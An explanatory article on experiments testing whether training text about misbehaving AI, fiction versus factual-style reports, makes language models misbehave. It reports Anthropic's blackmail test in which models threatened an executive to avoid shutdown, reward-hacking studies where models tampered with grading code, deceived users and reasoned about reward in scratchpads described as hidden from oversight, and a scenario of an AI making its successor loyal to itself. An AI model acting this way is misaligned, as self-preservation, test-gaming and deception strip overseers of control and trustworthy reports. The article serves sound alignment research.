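# Controlled experiments on the genre of training text about AI misbehavior

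## How text about AI can change a model's behavior

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write by predicting text. Its training text includes a great deal about AI, such as science fiction about machines that turn on the people who built them, news, and technical research on how AI systems go wrong. Since 2025, several research groups have run controlled experiments on whether such material makes a model behave badly. They train copies of a model on data that differs only in its text about AI, then put the copies through the same tests. This work has led to the narrower question of whether a model learns the same thing from a short story as from a research report that describes the same bad conduct.

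### The stages of training

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token slightly more likely. Over hundreds of billions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, styles and the habits of many kinds of character. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used 500 billion tokens of web text to pretrain models that are small by current standards. The models then went through midtraining, a shorter stage on another 50 billion tokens of selected text, with longer documents, higher-quality material and some multiple-choice questions.

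These two stages produce a base model, which has no settled personality. It continues whatever text it is given, whether that is the opening of a thriller or half a recipe. In post-training, developers train it on sample conversations and then reward its better answers, until it reliably plays one character, the Assistant, who replies helpfully and refuses dangerous requests. Post-training takes far less text than the earlier stages. The sample conversations that Tice and colleagues used came to about 4 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of what their models had already been trained on.

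### From a statement to an action

A sentence about AI in the pretraining data can change what a model does in a conversation where the sentence never comes up, even though most pretraining text describes the world and gives no instructions. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, meaning that the model acts on something it learned in training that the current prompt does not mention. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires the model to reach a conclusion that takes real reasoning while none of the steps appear in writing.

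Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, an article for general readers, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on text stating that a chatbot named Pangolin answers in German and that a company named Latent AI makes Pangolin. They then told the model that it was Latent's AI, and it answered in German. To do so, it had to link the company to the chatbot and the chatbot to German, then apply a statement about a third party to its own reply.

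That last step matters most for text about AI misbehavior, because such text seldom names the model in training. A novel about HAL 9000, the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, can affect a model's behavior only if training has somehow put the model and HAL in the same category. The evidence is also hard to interpret. Evans concedes that researchers often cannot be sure whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or memorized it, and says they get around this by choosing cases that are very unlikely to occur in the training data.

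### The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis

Misalignment is behavior that departs from what a model's developers intended, especially when the model deceives people, seeks power or resists correction. One common and fairly mundane form is reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the measure used to judge a task but defeats the task's purpose. For example, a coding model might rewrite the tests so that its broken program passes.

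Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind who posts online as TurnTrout, argued in March 2025 that writing about misalignment might help cause it. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, Turner gave the example of a blog post, written as earnest argument rather than as a story, which predicts that powerful models will have bad goals. Turner argued that training a powerful model to predict that post makes the model more likely to adopt bad goals. The general hypothesis that text depicting misbehaving AI makes models trained on it misbehave is now known as self-fulfilling misalignment.

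A base model told to act as a particular character can behave in many ways, some aligned and some not. Tice and colleagues call the probability distribution over these behaviors the alignment prior, an idea they credit to Turner. The hypothesis is that text about AI shifts this prior, and that enough of the shift survives post-training to show in the finished Assistant.

Critics have mostly disputed the second claim. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which advanced AI escapes human control, and some readers objected that publishing it might help bring the scenario about. The group replied in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, written around the time of Claude 4, a 2025 model family from Anthropic. It argues that post-training matters much more than pretraining. In the group's view, Claude mostly acts like the helpful character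 it was post-trained to play, not like the Terminator, and even shares its makers' concern for altruism and animal rights, which most internet text lacks. The group expects post-training to matter even more as developers spend more computing power on post-training with coding and mathematics problems. It also argues that one more scenario adds very little to the many existing stories about good and bad AIs.

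A reader commenting under that reply points out its weakness. Post-training covers only some situations, and in others a model may fall back on characters from pretraining. Claude's good manners are easiest to observe in ordinary chat, which post-training covers most densely, so they are weak evidence of how the model would act in a setting its developers did not prepare it for.

Others doubt that imitation is needed to explain the behavior. A science fiction writer commenting on the Transformer article argued that fictional AIs resist being switched off for the same reason real ones might, which is that almost any goal is easier to reach if you are still running. The writer argued that a capable enough system would work that out without reading novels. Turner, in the same article, called the hypothesis "pretty hypothetical" but thought the mechanism was probably real. Turner had noticed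 that the misbehavior now seen in models looks suspiciously like what people had predicted online, and offered three possible explanations: the predictions may have been right, researchers may find only what they look for, or the predictions may have contributed to the behavior.

Unlike the readers who objected to *AI 2027*, Turner does not want people to stop writing about misaligned AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, asked Turner to say so plainly, and Turner added a notice to the post saying that interventions should target AI training, not human conversation.

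### How experimenters change the training text

Filtering removes a kind of text from the training data, usually with an automatic screen such as a list of terms that flags any document containing them. It is the direct way to test how text already on the internet affects models. Its use for studying genre is limited because a list of terms selects documents by subject. A screen for "HAL 9000" will catch the novel, the film review and the philosophy paper that uses HAL as an example.

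Upsampling adds more of one kind of text than the training data would naturally contain. The added text is often synthetic, since another language model can write millions of documents on request. A related proposal, conditional pretraining, keeps bad examples in the data but labels them as bad, in the hope that the model learns to distinguish them from examples it should follow.

Running these experiments in pretraining takes a lot of computation. Tice and colleagues put each of their training runs at about 20,000 hours on an H100, a specialized AI chip. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) takes less, because experimenters train an existing model further on machine-written documents that resemble ordinary web text. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used SDF to plant false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F. Its procedure is typical of the method.

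The experimenters begin with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including its background and consequences. A language model then lists types of document that world might contain (academic papers, news articles, textbooks), comes up with specific documents of each type, writes them, and critiques and revises the drafts. The experimenters mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a tag at the start of each synthetic one. Without the tags and web pages, the trained model tends to bring up the claim when asked about something else. Finally, they train the model to predict the next token of the mixture, as in pretraining, without instructing it to believe the claim.

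The details of the method vary between studies. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used 10,000 generated documents per fact for its standard SDF models, including scripts and commentary. Studies also introduce the documents at different stages of training, which may matter more. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on them after it had already been through post-training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a base model on the documents and then on conversations, which is closer to how commercial models are exposed to text about AI.

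However, the AI Futures Project objects that documents added in a late, concentrated dose stand out far more than they would if scattered through a pretraining corpus, so SDF experiments may overstate the effect of text on the internet. The SDF recipe also deliberately calls for many document types, such as papers, news stories and film scripts, so researchers can't attribute a change in the model's behavior to any one genre.

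### Why genre became a question

A blackmail test brought the question into the news. In 2025 Anthropic put its own and other companies' models in charge of email at a fictional firm, Summit Bridge, where the model would discover that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in up to 96% of runs, and models from several other developers did much the same. As The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) points out, the test deliberately cornered the models, and Anthropic says it has not seen the behavior in real use.

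In May 2026 Anthropic gave three versions of what it thought had gone wrong, and they do not quite match. On X, the company blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", which could be text of any genre. In the technical account, Kutasov and colleagues wrote that the model had most likely learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction. Anthropic's article for the public, *Teaching Claude why*, traces the behavior to the pretrained model, which post-training had failed to correct, and does not single out any kind of text. The science fiction explanation was an inference. Kutasov and colleagues tested a remedy, training on stories about admirable AIs, but they did not remove science fiction from a model's training data to see whether the blackmail stopped.

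Commentators pointed to different genres. The Next Web listed Reddit threads about Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films, along with decades of science fiction and "earnest think-pieces about misalignment". Elon Musk wrote "So it was Yud's fault?", referring to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for seriously arguing that superintelligent AI threatens humanity, and then added "Maybe me too" (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Maybe me too’*). Futurism's *Blame Game* accused Anthropic of shifting responsibility onto everyone who writes about AI, including journalists and novelists. By November, some commentators were again focusing on fiction. Finn (2026), in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, compared developers to parents who tell their toddlers about little except the worst decisions people have ever made.

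Behind the quarrel are three different expectations about what a model takes from a text.

One explanation is that stories teach a model roles. A base model has learned thousands of characters and the plots they appear in, and when a prompt resembles the start of a story, the model continues it. Kutasov and colleagues explain the blackmail this way. The prompt described an email system about to be shut down, with a secret in its inbox, and in their account the model took this for the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in such stories do. If they are right, fiction should do the most damage, mainly in dramatic situations, and a request to fix a spreadsheet should be safe. The same reasoning explains why they used stories to correct the behavior, since a narrator can show a character's reasons and state of mind as well as its actions.

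Another expectation is that models learn beliefs about AI from factual reports. Models get most of their knowledge of the world from documents that state things, so a document stating that AI systems cheat should teach them that too. Since the Assistant is an AI system, a model could then infer through out-of-context reasoning that the Assistant cheats. Hu, Wright and colleagues based their experiment in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* on this idea, using documents that discuss a model's tendency to cheat but never show it cheating. A novel makes no claims about real machines, so a model that has learned to tell novels from news might discount it. On this view, factual text is the worrying kind, and it should affect behavior on routine tasks as well as dramatic ones.

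Research papers can also give a model know-how, a second hazard that has little to do with belief. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI security nonprofit, argues in the Transformer article for filtering discussions of security measures out of training data, so that a misaligned model would have to work out for itself how to get past them. An experimenter who finds that papers do more harm than stories would need to check whether belief or know-how was responsible.

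Alternatively, genre may make no difference. Pretraining rewards predicting the right next token whether the passage comes from a novel or a safety report, and nothing in the procedure marks either as true. If the effect depends on how often AI and treachery appear together, then a story about a robot uprising and a paper on deceptive models would shift a model's behavior in the same direction, and filtering out only the fiction would leave much of the problem in place. A model can probably do without the fiction, but it may need the safety research. As one commenter on Turner's post pointed out, people hope to use AI to help make later AI safe, and it is hard to see how a model could do that work without knowing how such systems fail.

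## What it means to vary the genre of a text

An experiment on genre has to change the genre of some training text and keep everything else the same. This is hard because a short story and a research paper about the same misbehaving AI differ in several ways at once. Readers take the story as fiction and the paper as a claim about the world. The story usually follows a character through a series of events, while the paper gives totals and explanations. The story may spell out the AI's lie in dialogue, and the paper may mention only that the AI lied. If a model trained on one text later behaves worse than a model trained on the other, any of these differences could be responsible.

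### The properties that make up a genre

The most obvious property is how a text is presented. Fiction is presented as invented, as in a short story. Factual-style text has the form of a report of real events or findings, whether or not they happened. Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, review half a century of attempts by philosophers and literary scholars to define how fiction is presented. John Searle and Ann Banfield looked for strategies and grammatical features that distinguish fiction, which Banfield called "signposts". Richard Walsh later described fictionality as a recognisable way of using language, and James Phelan argued that readers absorbed in a character's fortunes still remember that somebody made the character up for a purpose. None of these accounts equates fiction with falsehood, since a false sentence that would be a mistake or a lie in a newspaper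 is neither in a novel.

Human readers can also judge a text's genre from its cover, its byline or its shelf in a shop. A language model in training gets only tokens, often from just part of the document. During pretraining, the models that Tice and colleagues built took in at most 2,048 tokens at a time, so a passage from the middle of a long novel would have reached them without its title page, and only the prose could have marked it as fiction.

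A label is a statement attached to a text about its status, such as a line at the top explaining that a short story follows. It can be changed without changing the text, and it can be wrong. Slocum and colleagues tried several labels on the documents they used to plant false facts, including a plain warning that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, the description "a fake document from Makebelievistan", and a list of the particular claims that were untrue. The warnings weakened belief only in glaring falsehoods, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They had little or no effect on more plausible claims, although the model easily recognised, when asked, that the labelled documents were false.

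Training on chats that opened with an instruction to pretend the claims were true prevented the model from believing them. The same instruction at the top of documents reduced belief but didn't fully prevent it. Slocum and colleagues suggest that pretending gives the model a role, and that it learns the claims as part of that role without changing its ordinary truthful character. If so, fiction might offer some of the same protection, since a storyteller is also pretending. But they labeled the text as false rather than as a story, so their experiment doesn't settle this.

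Narrative arranges material as a sequence of events involving characters, while exposition explains or summarises it. Both appear in fiction and nonfiction. A newspaper's hour-by-hour reconstruction of a bank robbery is factual narrative, and *Moby-Dick* has whole chapters of exposition about whales.

Genre is easy to confuse with the difference between demonstration and description. A demonstration shows a behavior being carried out, and a description states that it occurs. A story can describe deception by having its narrator mention that an AI deceived its engineers, and a technical paper can demonstrate deception by printing the full transcript in an appendix. Hu and colleagues only described cheating in their documents, and a story version would be hard to write without adding demonstrations.

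The identity of the misbehaving character also matters. The character may be a real model such as Claude, a fictional AI or a human. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on stories that contained only people and found that the Assistant picked up a character's habits more often when the character resembled it, for example by being helpful and polite rather than dismissive. So if an experimenter compares stories about a sneering rogue machine with reports about a courteous office assistant, the reports might do more harm because the model has more in common with their subject, rather than because of their genre.

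### Invented is not the same as fictional

The remaining property is whether the events happened. A text is invented if its events didn't happen, and fictional if it presents itself as fiction. A fabricated news report is invented but written in a factual style. A novel that closely follows a real murder trial is fiction, though most of its events happened. The distinction matters here because almost all the text in these experiments is invented, but much of it is not fiction.

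For example, one training document from Tice and colleagues has a headline and a San Francisco dateline of July 2025. It reports on a safety exercise at "NovaAI Safety Lab" in which an AI chose to make its reasoning easier for humans to follow. A language model made up the lab, the exercise and the AI's choice, but nothing in the article indicates that it is fiction.

Researchers often call such documents fictional. Hu and colleagues wrote that their documents describe "a fictional setting" in which Claude cheats or never cheats, although the documents present this as fact. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) defines SDF as "generating documents about a fictional universe where certain facts are true". OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reuses the documents from Tice and colleagues and calls them "fictional scenarios", although it lists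 papers, news articles, lecture transcripts and textbook chapters among them. In each case "fictional" means that the experimenters made up the content. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* avoids this ambiguity by describing its documents as ones that "assume the fact is true".

The loose usage can mislead anyone who wants to know whether science fiction is to blame. OpenAI tested a mixture in which most of the document types are factual in style, but a literal reader of its post would think it had tested stories about AI, and would take the finding that the effects mostly faded after further training as good news about stories. The documents from Hu and colleagues are an even clearer case. If training on them makes a model cheat, that supports the theory that models learn beliefs from apparent reports, but it is not evidence about novels.

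### Cases that are hard to classify

Some texts fit the definitions badly, and several of them appear in the training data of these experiments.

| Text | Presented as | Did the events happen? | Narrative or exposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | A forecast | Not when it appeared | Narrative |
| Synopsis of a film nobody made | Factual-style text about a fiction | No | Some of each |
| Invented news feature on a simulated experiment | Factual-style | No | Mostly exposition |
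| Textbook chapter on a "hypothetical" AI | Factual-style, with a built-in label | No | Exposition |
| Short story set in an ordinary office | Fiction | No | Narrative |

*AI 2027* recounts in the present tense how an AI called Agent-4 works to make its successor loyal to itself instead of to its developers. It has characters and a plot, but its authors offered it as a serious guess about the future, so it is neither a report of real events nor fiction. How a model takes it may depend on which part it gets, since the explanation of the reasoning reads like a forecast and a page from the middle reads like a thriller. Because a text can have a plot without being fiction, it would be safer for experimenters to treat forecasts as a separate genre.

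A plot summary is factual text about fiction. An encyclopedia's account of *2001* correctly reports that HAL kills most of the crew, without implying that a real computer killed anyone. The synopses in the dataset from Tice and colleagues are one step further removed from reality, because the films don't exist. In one of them, *Seed of Alignment*, an AI named Lumen designs its own successors and decides to make the effort to give them good values. The synopsis lists reasons for this decision, much like the lists in the research papers from the same dataset. The prompt that produced all these documents asked for an explanation of the AI's choice, so every genre contains a fair amount of exposition.

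Plot summaries also make it harder to keep fiction out of a model's training data. Roland and So compared two versions of BERT, an early language model from Google, one trained on Wikipedia alone and the other on Wikipedia plus about 7,000 novels. Wikipedia contains many plot summaries, so the model trained only on Wikipedia still learned what happens in novels.

OpenAI prints the opening of a news feature from the dataset about a simulated experiment in which an AI checking another AI's code notices a security flaw and keeps quiet. The article is invented, and the study it describes never took place. Real journalism can also report on made-up situations. When reporters covered Anthropic's blackmail test, the experiment and the model's threats were real, but the company and the executive were made up. Both kinds of article are factual-style, because a report of a study is still a report when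 the situation inside the study is made up. The made-up situation does change the content, however. "An AI hid a flaw during a test" is a weaker claim than "an AI hid a flaw in a bank's software", and a fair comparison between genres would have to make the same claim in each.

Some of the factual-style documents contain hints that their content is invented. A textbook chapter in the dataset opens with the statement that it "analyzes a hypothetical scenario", and an invented research paper presents "a hypothetical safety case". These phrases act as labels within the text itself. If they are more common in papers than in news articles, a comparison of the two genres also compares labelled with unlabelled text.

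A story can have a realistic setting and still be fiction. The stories in *Story Imprinting* are 500 to 1,000 words long and show people asking each other for help with things like planning a trip or merging spreadsheets. The researchers say the stories are not meant to resemble typical fiction, since they are very short and have no clear plot. Read alone, one of them could pass for a real anecdote from work. The training format marked them as fiction, however, because in each example a user asked for a story and the Assistant supplied one. The researchers also ran versions that presented the stories as plain documents, without the request.

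### A test for studies of genre

An arm is one training condition in an experiment, and the dose is how many tokens of the text under study a model is trained on. A study can isolate the effect of genre only if its arms have the same content and dose and differ in genre alone.

Two texts have the same content if the same sort of AI does the same things in both, for the same reasons and with the same results. A text's genre can change while its content stays the same. Tice and colleagues had a language model turn the passage about Agent-4 into a test question, and other models then turned the question into textbook chapters, in which an AI makes either the good or the bad choice about its successor. If content differs between arms, the resulting models may differ only because they learned about different events. Roland and So's comparison has this problem, since novels and encyclopedia articles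 cover different subjects. It can show what novels as a whole add to a model, but not how much of that comes from their being fiction.

In another experiment by Tice and colleagues, the texts being compared differed in more than genre. They compared their main documents about well-behaved AIs with two collections of stories, adding each to the midtraining data of models whose training text they had filtered. One collection was public-domain fiction rewritten to include a good AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. The other followed a virtuous character identified by a special symbol instead of a name. The stories did much worse at making models choose the aligned action on their tests. However, the main documents described the high-stakes dilemmas used in the tests, and few of the stories did. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that this similarity may be the main reason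 for the gap. The result is therefore poor evidence that fiction works worse, though it is fair evidence that material close to the test works better.

The doses in that experiment also differed, with about 881 million tokens of rewritten fiction, about 346 million of other stories and roughly 500 million of the main documents. Dose can have a large effect. Slocum and colleagues trained models on between 500 and 40,000 documents about a false claim, and belief usually appeared somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 million to 5 million tokens. An experiment that used stories at the bottom of that range and reports at the top could therefore get opposite results for the two genres even if genre had no effect. Too large a dose can hide a real difference. By 10,000 documents, models already answered direct questions about the more plausible claims as if they were true, so two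 genres that differed in strength might look equal because both had reached the maximum score.

An experiment can still be valid when its conditions use unequal amounts of text, if the experimenters check whether the difference affected the results. Hu and colleagues used 149.9 million tokens of documents describing a cheating Claude and 92.3 million describing an honest one. They tested the models at intervals during training and found that most of the change had happened by about 59 million tokens, which suggests that the extra text mattered little.

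Tice and colleagues point out that many of the tokens in fiction describe scenery, plot and other characters. A story arm with the same token count as a report arm will therefore contain fewer AI actions, and matching the number of actions will make the story arm longer. An experimenter has to choose which to match, or write stories as dense as reports, which may no longer read much like stories.

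The third condition, that nothing except genre differs, is the easiest to break without noticing. For example, the arms may also differ in variety. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed only how many different prompts had produced them. More variety made little difference when they asked a model about the claim directly, but it made the model much better at applying the claim in related situations. An arm of short stories from one recipe, compared with an arm of papers, news reports and lectures, would therefore differ in variety as well as in genre. The same group also compared synthetic documents with plain expository passages about the same false claim. The passages were shorter, so the group generated more of them to equalise the tokens, and the documents still worked better. Content and dose were nearly matched in that comparison, but the documents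 mixed many formats.

Comparing a text only with no text at all is also a mistake. In *The Moltbook Files* (2026), researchers further trained models on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The models became less truthful and scored lower on alignment, but models trained on the same amount of text from Reddit, where most of the posters are human, declined by a similar amount. The damage therefore seems to come from training on social media posts in general. Similarly, if a model behaves worse after training on robot stories, researchers cannot attribute the change to fiction unless they also train a model on reports of the same events.

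Even a study that meets all three conditions may not identify which part of genre caused the effect. If it replaces whole short stories with news reports, it changes the presentation, and probably the amount of narrative and demonstration too. The result would still help a developer decide which documents to filter, but to find the cause, an experimenter has to change one property at a time.

*Story Imprinting* used one language model to write a conversation in which one person helps another with a task, and a second model to add narration around the finished dialogue. In one set of 4,000 stories, the narration hinted through posture and metaphor that the helper enjoyed working on spreadsheets. In another it hinted at dislike, and in a third it gave no hint either way. The characters' spoken advice stayed the same, so any difference in the trained models' taste for spreadsheets had to come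 from the narration.

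## Documents that state or deny that a model cheats

*Story Imprinting* kept a conversation fixed and changed the narration around it. In an earlier Anthropic experiment from January 2025, Hu and colleagues kept the kind of document roughly the same and changed the claim, so that one set of documents said that Claude cheats and another said that it never does. They called the work preliminary and asked readers to treat it like something a colleague might share at a lab meeting, but its design separates the effect of reading that a model cheats from the effect of reading a lot about cheating.

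### The planted claims

Each set of documents is based on a short list of facts about Claude and its training. Several of these facts concern reward, the score a model gets in reinforcement learning. In this part of post-training, a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever scored well. Four facts on one list have a counterpart on the other.

| Subject | Set denying that Claude cheats | Set asserting that Claude cheats |
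|---|---|---|
| Claude's main aim | Fulfil the user's intent | Maximise its reward |
| Whether Claude reward hacks | Never | Always, given the chance |
| Anthropic's training tasks | Fully secure against reward hacking | Open to reward hacking |
| Most efficient way to earn reward | Follow the user's intent | Reward hack |

The cheating list has three more facts, all linking the pursuit of reward to cheating. According to one, a language model that focuses on maximising reward will naturally drift toward reward hacking. The cheating set is larger because of these extra facts.

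Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote both sets using a three-stage pipeline from an earlier Anthropic study. The team compared word frequencies in the two sets with those in Wikipedia and found that both used terms for AI and reward hacking much more often, and to about the same degree. Because both sets mention cheating about equally often, the frequency of those mentions alone can't explain a difference between the trained models.

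The two document sets aren't perfectly matched. The cheating set's extra length seems to have mattered little, but its three extra facts may have, because the models were presumably trained on them from the start. Part of the gap between the two arms may therefore come from the cheating set giving more support for its claim.

The team trained several base models on one set of documents or the other, for three passes. Most of the models came from an internal series of different sizes, the largest labelled XL. One was a base version of Haiku, Anthropic's smaller commercial model.

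### How the models behaved

The main test used requests an office worker might make, each with some temptation to cut corners. One asked for a technical review that would give a positive impression of a phone. Another asked for a list of likely political donors and specified that only their number and wealth would count. For each request, a language model had written a criterion for reward hacking, such as playing down faults that buyers had reported, and an automated classifier judged the answers against it. Base models don't reliably answer requests, so the prompt opened with a few sample exchanges, all honest. The models could reason in a scratchpad, which the prompt described as hidden from oversight.

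| Measure | Before the documents | After the cheating set | After the never-cheats set |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL: reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku: reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| XL: reasoning about how to get reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku: reasoning about how to get reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

The first two rows are the most informative. Both sets of documents discuss reward hacking extensively, but one raised the rate and the other lowered it, which suggests that exposure to the topic isn't the only thing that matters.

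The drops are small, little more than a percentage point, and the pattern has exceptions. The cheating set did not raise reward hacking in the model labelled L, and Hu and colleagues don't know why. The never-cheats set did not lower it in the smallest model, S, which strayed from the request in 10 to 15 percent of its answers even before it saw any documents. The criteria are also loose. One is whether the model used "overly complex or pretentious language", a fault that an honest answer can easily have.

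The effect is clearer in the scratchpads. Training on the cheating set made every model reason more about how to get reward, and the effect was greater in larger models. The never-cheats set also increased this reasoning slightly. Hu and colleagues attribute that increase to documents arguing that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward. These documents would reassure a reader about Claude's behavior, but they still present Claude as a system that thinks about reward, and the models seem to have learned some of that too.

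To test whether the effect extended to other behavior, the team gave the Haiku models reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct formatting. The model trained on the cheating set then deceived more often and was more likely to match its answers to a user's stated politics. The never-cheats set reduced the political matching but left deception unchanged. In a programming test, models could tamper with the code that graded their work. The cheating set raised the rate of attempts from 0.02% to 0.09%, and only the model trained on it succeeded, in 0.03% of cases. Models trained on either set wrote correct programs less often than models trained on neither.

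### What survived realistic post-training

Hu and colleagues then tried post-training closer to that of a commercial model. They trained some Haiku models on sample conversations between people and an assistant, and others with reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers.

Both methods removed the most worrying effects. Attempts to tamper with the grading code fell to zero or to a rate the team could not distinguish from zero. The increase in deception also disappeared, except in one version of the reinforcement learning, where deceptive reasoning still rose from 0.1% to 1.5%.

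Models trained on the cheating set still reward hacked slightly more after every kind of post-training, though the team warns that some of these differences may be noise. The never-cheats set kept its benefit after reinforcement learning but lost it after training on sample conversations. Effects on political flattery persisted in some versions but not others, with no clear pattern. The team expects a commercial pipeline, which uses both methods in turn, to weaken the effects further.

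In another experiment, the team took models that hardly reasoned about reward after post-training and trained them on tasks that rewarded cheating. All of them cheated more. The models trained earlier on the cheating documents also began reasoning about reward much more often than the others, a difference that a test right after post-training would have missed. So post-training may hide what a model learned from documents without erasing it, and later training can bring it back.

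Hu and colleagues list the volume of text as the study's main weakness. Their models trained on either 92.3 million or 149.9 million tokens about a single subject, all at the end of pretraining. For this reason, they say the results don't point to an immediate safety problem in current models.

### Changing a claim and changing its presentation

The experiment isolates the effect of a claim and doesn't compare genres, because both sets of documents are written in a factual style. Hu and colleagues describe their documents as resembling pretraining data. Anthropic describes the documents in the earlier study, which supplied the pipeline, as "designed to resemble realistic internet data". *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, a later paper from 2026 that used a similar three-stage pipeline for 49,152 documents, is more explicit. Its instructions to the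 writing model require each document to be "indistinguishable from a real-world document". A short story can't easily meet that requirement unless it convincingly imitates a published one, and even then it would still have the features that mark it as a story.

Genre was therefore roughly constant across the two sets of documents in the Anthropic experiment. But the pipeline generated each set separately, with no guarantee that a document in one had a counterpart of the same genre in the other, so one set could have contained more textbooks or blog posts.

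*Social Priors* (2026) uses a tighter design. Its training documents are about people who use AI assistants, and each set describes these users differently, as kind, exploitative, ambitious or simply focused on the task. The researchers first wrote blueprints that each fixed a document's genre, outline, length, task and named characters. A language model then wrote four versions from each blueprint, one for each kind of user, which produced 12,358 matched documents per set. Every version presents its claim as an established finding or as background that needs no argument. Because the documents are matched, a difference between two trained models is much harder to attribute to one set having more of some genre.

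Slocum and colleagues ran the opposite experiment with their false facts, keeping the claim and changing the presentation. They had a language model edit the documents so that the people and institutions making the claim were famous, invented but believable, or missing. None of these changes affected how firmly the trained model believed the claim. Making the documents look more realistic also strengthened belief much less than making them more direct and consistent with one another. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but that edit often made the documents vaguer, so the cause is unclear.

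Those results suggest that who a text is attributed to has little effect on what a model learns from it. But the experiments used ordinary false facts rather than claims about the model's own conduct, and every version was written in a factual style. Anthropic later trained models on a mixture that included openly fictional stories, which is a larger change in presentation than a different attribution.

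### Warnings that the documents are false

A small research note from 2026 describes an experiment with a stronger change of presentation in documents about reward hacking. Other researchers had recently reported that models trained on documents labelled false tend to believe the content anyway, a pattern they named negation neglect. The experiment tested whether this held for cheating, and whether a model trained on the warnings would cheat less.

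The documents came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, used about 70,000 generated fake news articles, research papers and blog posts that described several ways to pass a programming test without solving the problem. The instructions for generating them neither stressed nor played down any link between such cheating and worse behavior. For the note, a language model added a warning that the content was false to the start and end of each document, leaving the claims and style of the main text unchanged.

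One group of models trained on the original documents, another on the labelled ones, and a third on neither. All started from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mid-sized open model from Alibaba. Each group then went through two runs of reinforcement learning on 93 programming problems with faulty tests.

The warnings did not stop the models learning about the cheating methods. When asked about reward hacking, both groups trained on documents mentioned those methods far more often than the untrained model did. This is weaker evidence of belief than it seems, because the measure only counted key terms. A model that wrote "this method is a myth" would have scored as well as one that recommended it. The warnings also fit the content poorly, because the methods work whether or not a news article about them is genuine, so a reader could learn them even from an article marked as fabricated.

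During reinforcement learning, models trained on the documents tended to cheat, while models trained on none of them did not, though the rates varied from run to run. The rates looked similar for labelled and unlabelled documents. Most of the cheating used a simpler shortcut than the ones the documents taught, so the documents may have made models more inclined to cheat without supplying the method.

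The note's misalignment score is the average rate of bad behavior on six tests, which ranged from open questions about the model's goals to a scenario in which an AI can frame a colleague. The table gives the scores after the models were trained on the documents and before reinforcement learning.

| Training documents | Seed 42 | Seed 123 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, no warning | 0.062 | 0.142 |
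| Reward hacking, with warnings | 0.147 | 0.073 |

The untrained model scored 0.023. The warnings appear to have more than doubled misalignment with the first seed and halved it with the second. But repeating the same training changed the score by as much as adding the warnings did, so these results aren't enough to tell whether the warnings had any effect. With only two seeds, an effect would have to be very large to be detectable.

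All four scores are above the untrained model's. The author also trained models on documents about two unrelated false claims, with the same style of warning, and these scored only 0.043 and 0.032. Perhaps the subject of reward hacking raises misalignment and the warnings matter little. That fits part of what Golechha and colleagues found with the unlabelled documents, which, before any reinforcement learning, significantly raised misalignment in two of their four models and made no significant difference in the other two. However, the note's comparison rests on one run for each unrelated claim, and its author, who did the work in a few days, calls the findings suggestive.

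### Documents that describe cheating as good conduct

Experiments can also keep the documents' factual style the same and vary whether they state or deny that a model cheats. This idea comes from a problem in reinforcement learning called emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in general. For example, models that learn to cheat on programming tasks sometimes go on to deceive people or undermine oversight.

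*Maybe we should pretrain on synthetic data about good-but-reward-hacking AIs*, a post on an AI safety forum, attributes this to the characters a model has learned from its training text. On this account, a newly post-trained model assigns a fairly high probability to being a good AI. When it then cheats, which good AIs in its training text hardly ever do, most of that probability shifts to being a bad AI. A third character, an AI that exploits loopholes in training but otherwise behaves well, would explain the cheating just as well, but it barely appears in the training text.

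The reasoning applies Bayes' rule, which multiplies how likely each character was beforehand by how likely that character is to cheat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives a 90% chance to the good character, 9% to the bad one and 1% to the good character that cheats, and that the good one cheats 1% of the time and the other two half the time. After one act of cheating, the chance of the bad character rises from 9% to about 76%. If extra documents had first raised the good cheater from 1% to 30%, at the expense of the plain good character, the bad character would reach only about 22%. The post proposes writing such documents, but notes that they might make cheating more salient, so that a model starts cheating sooner.

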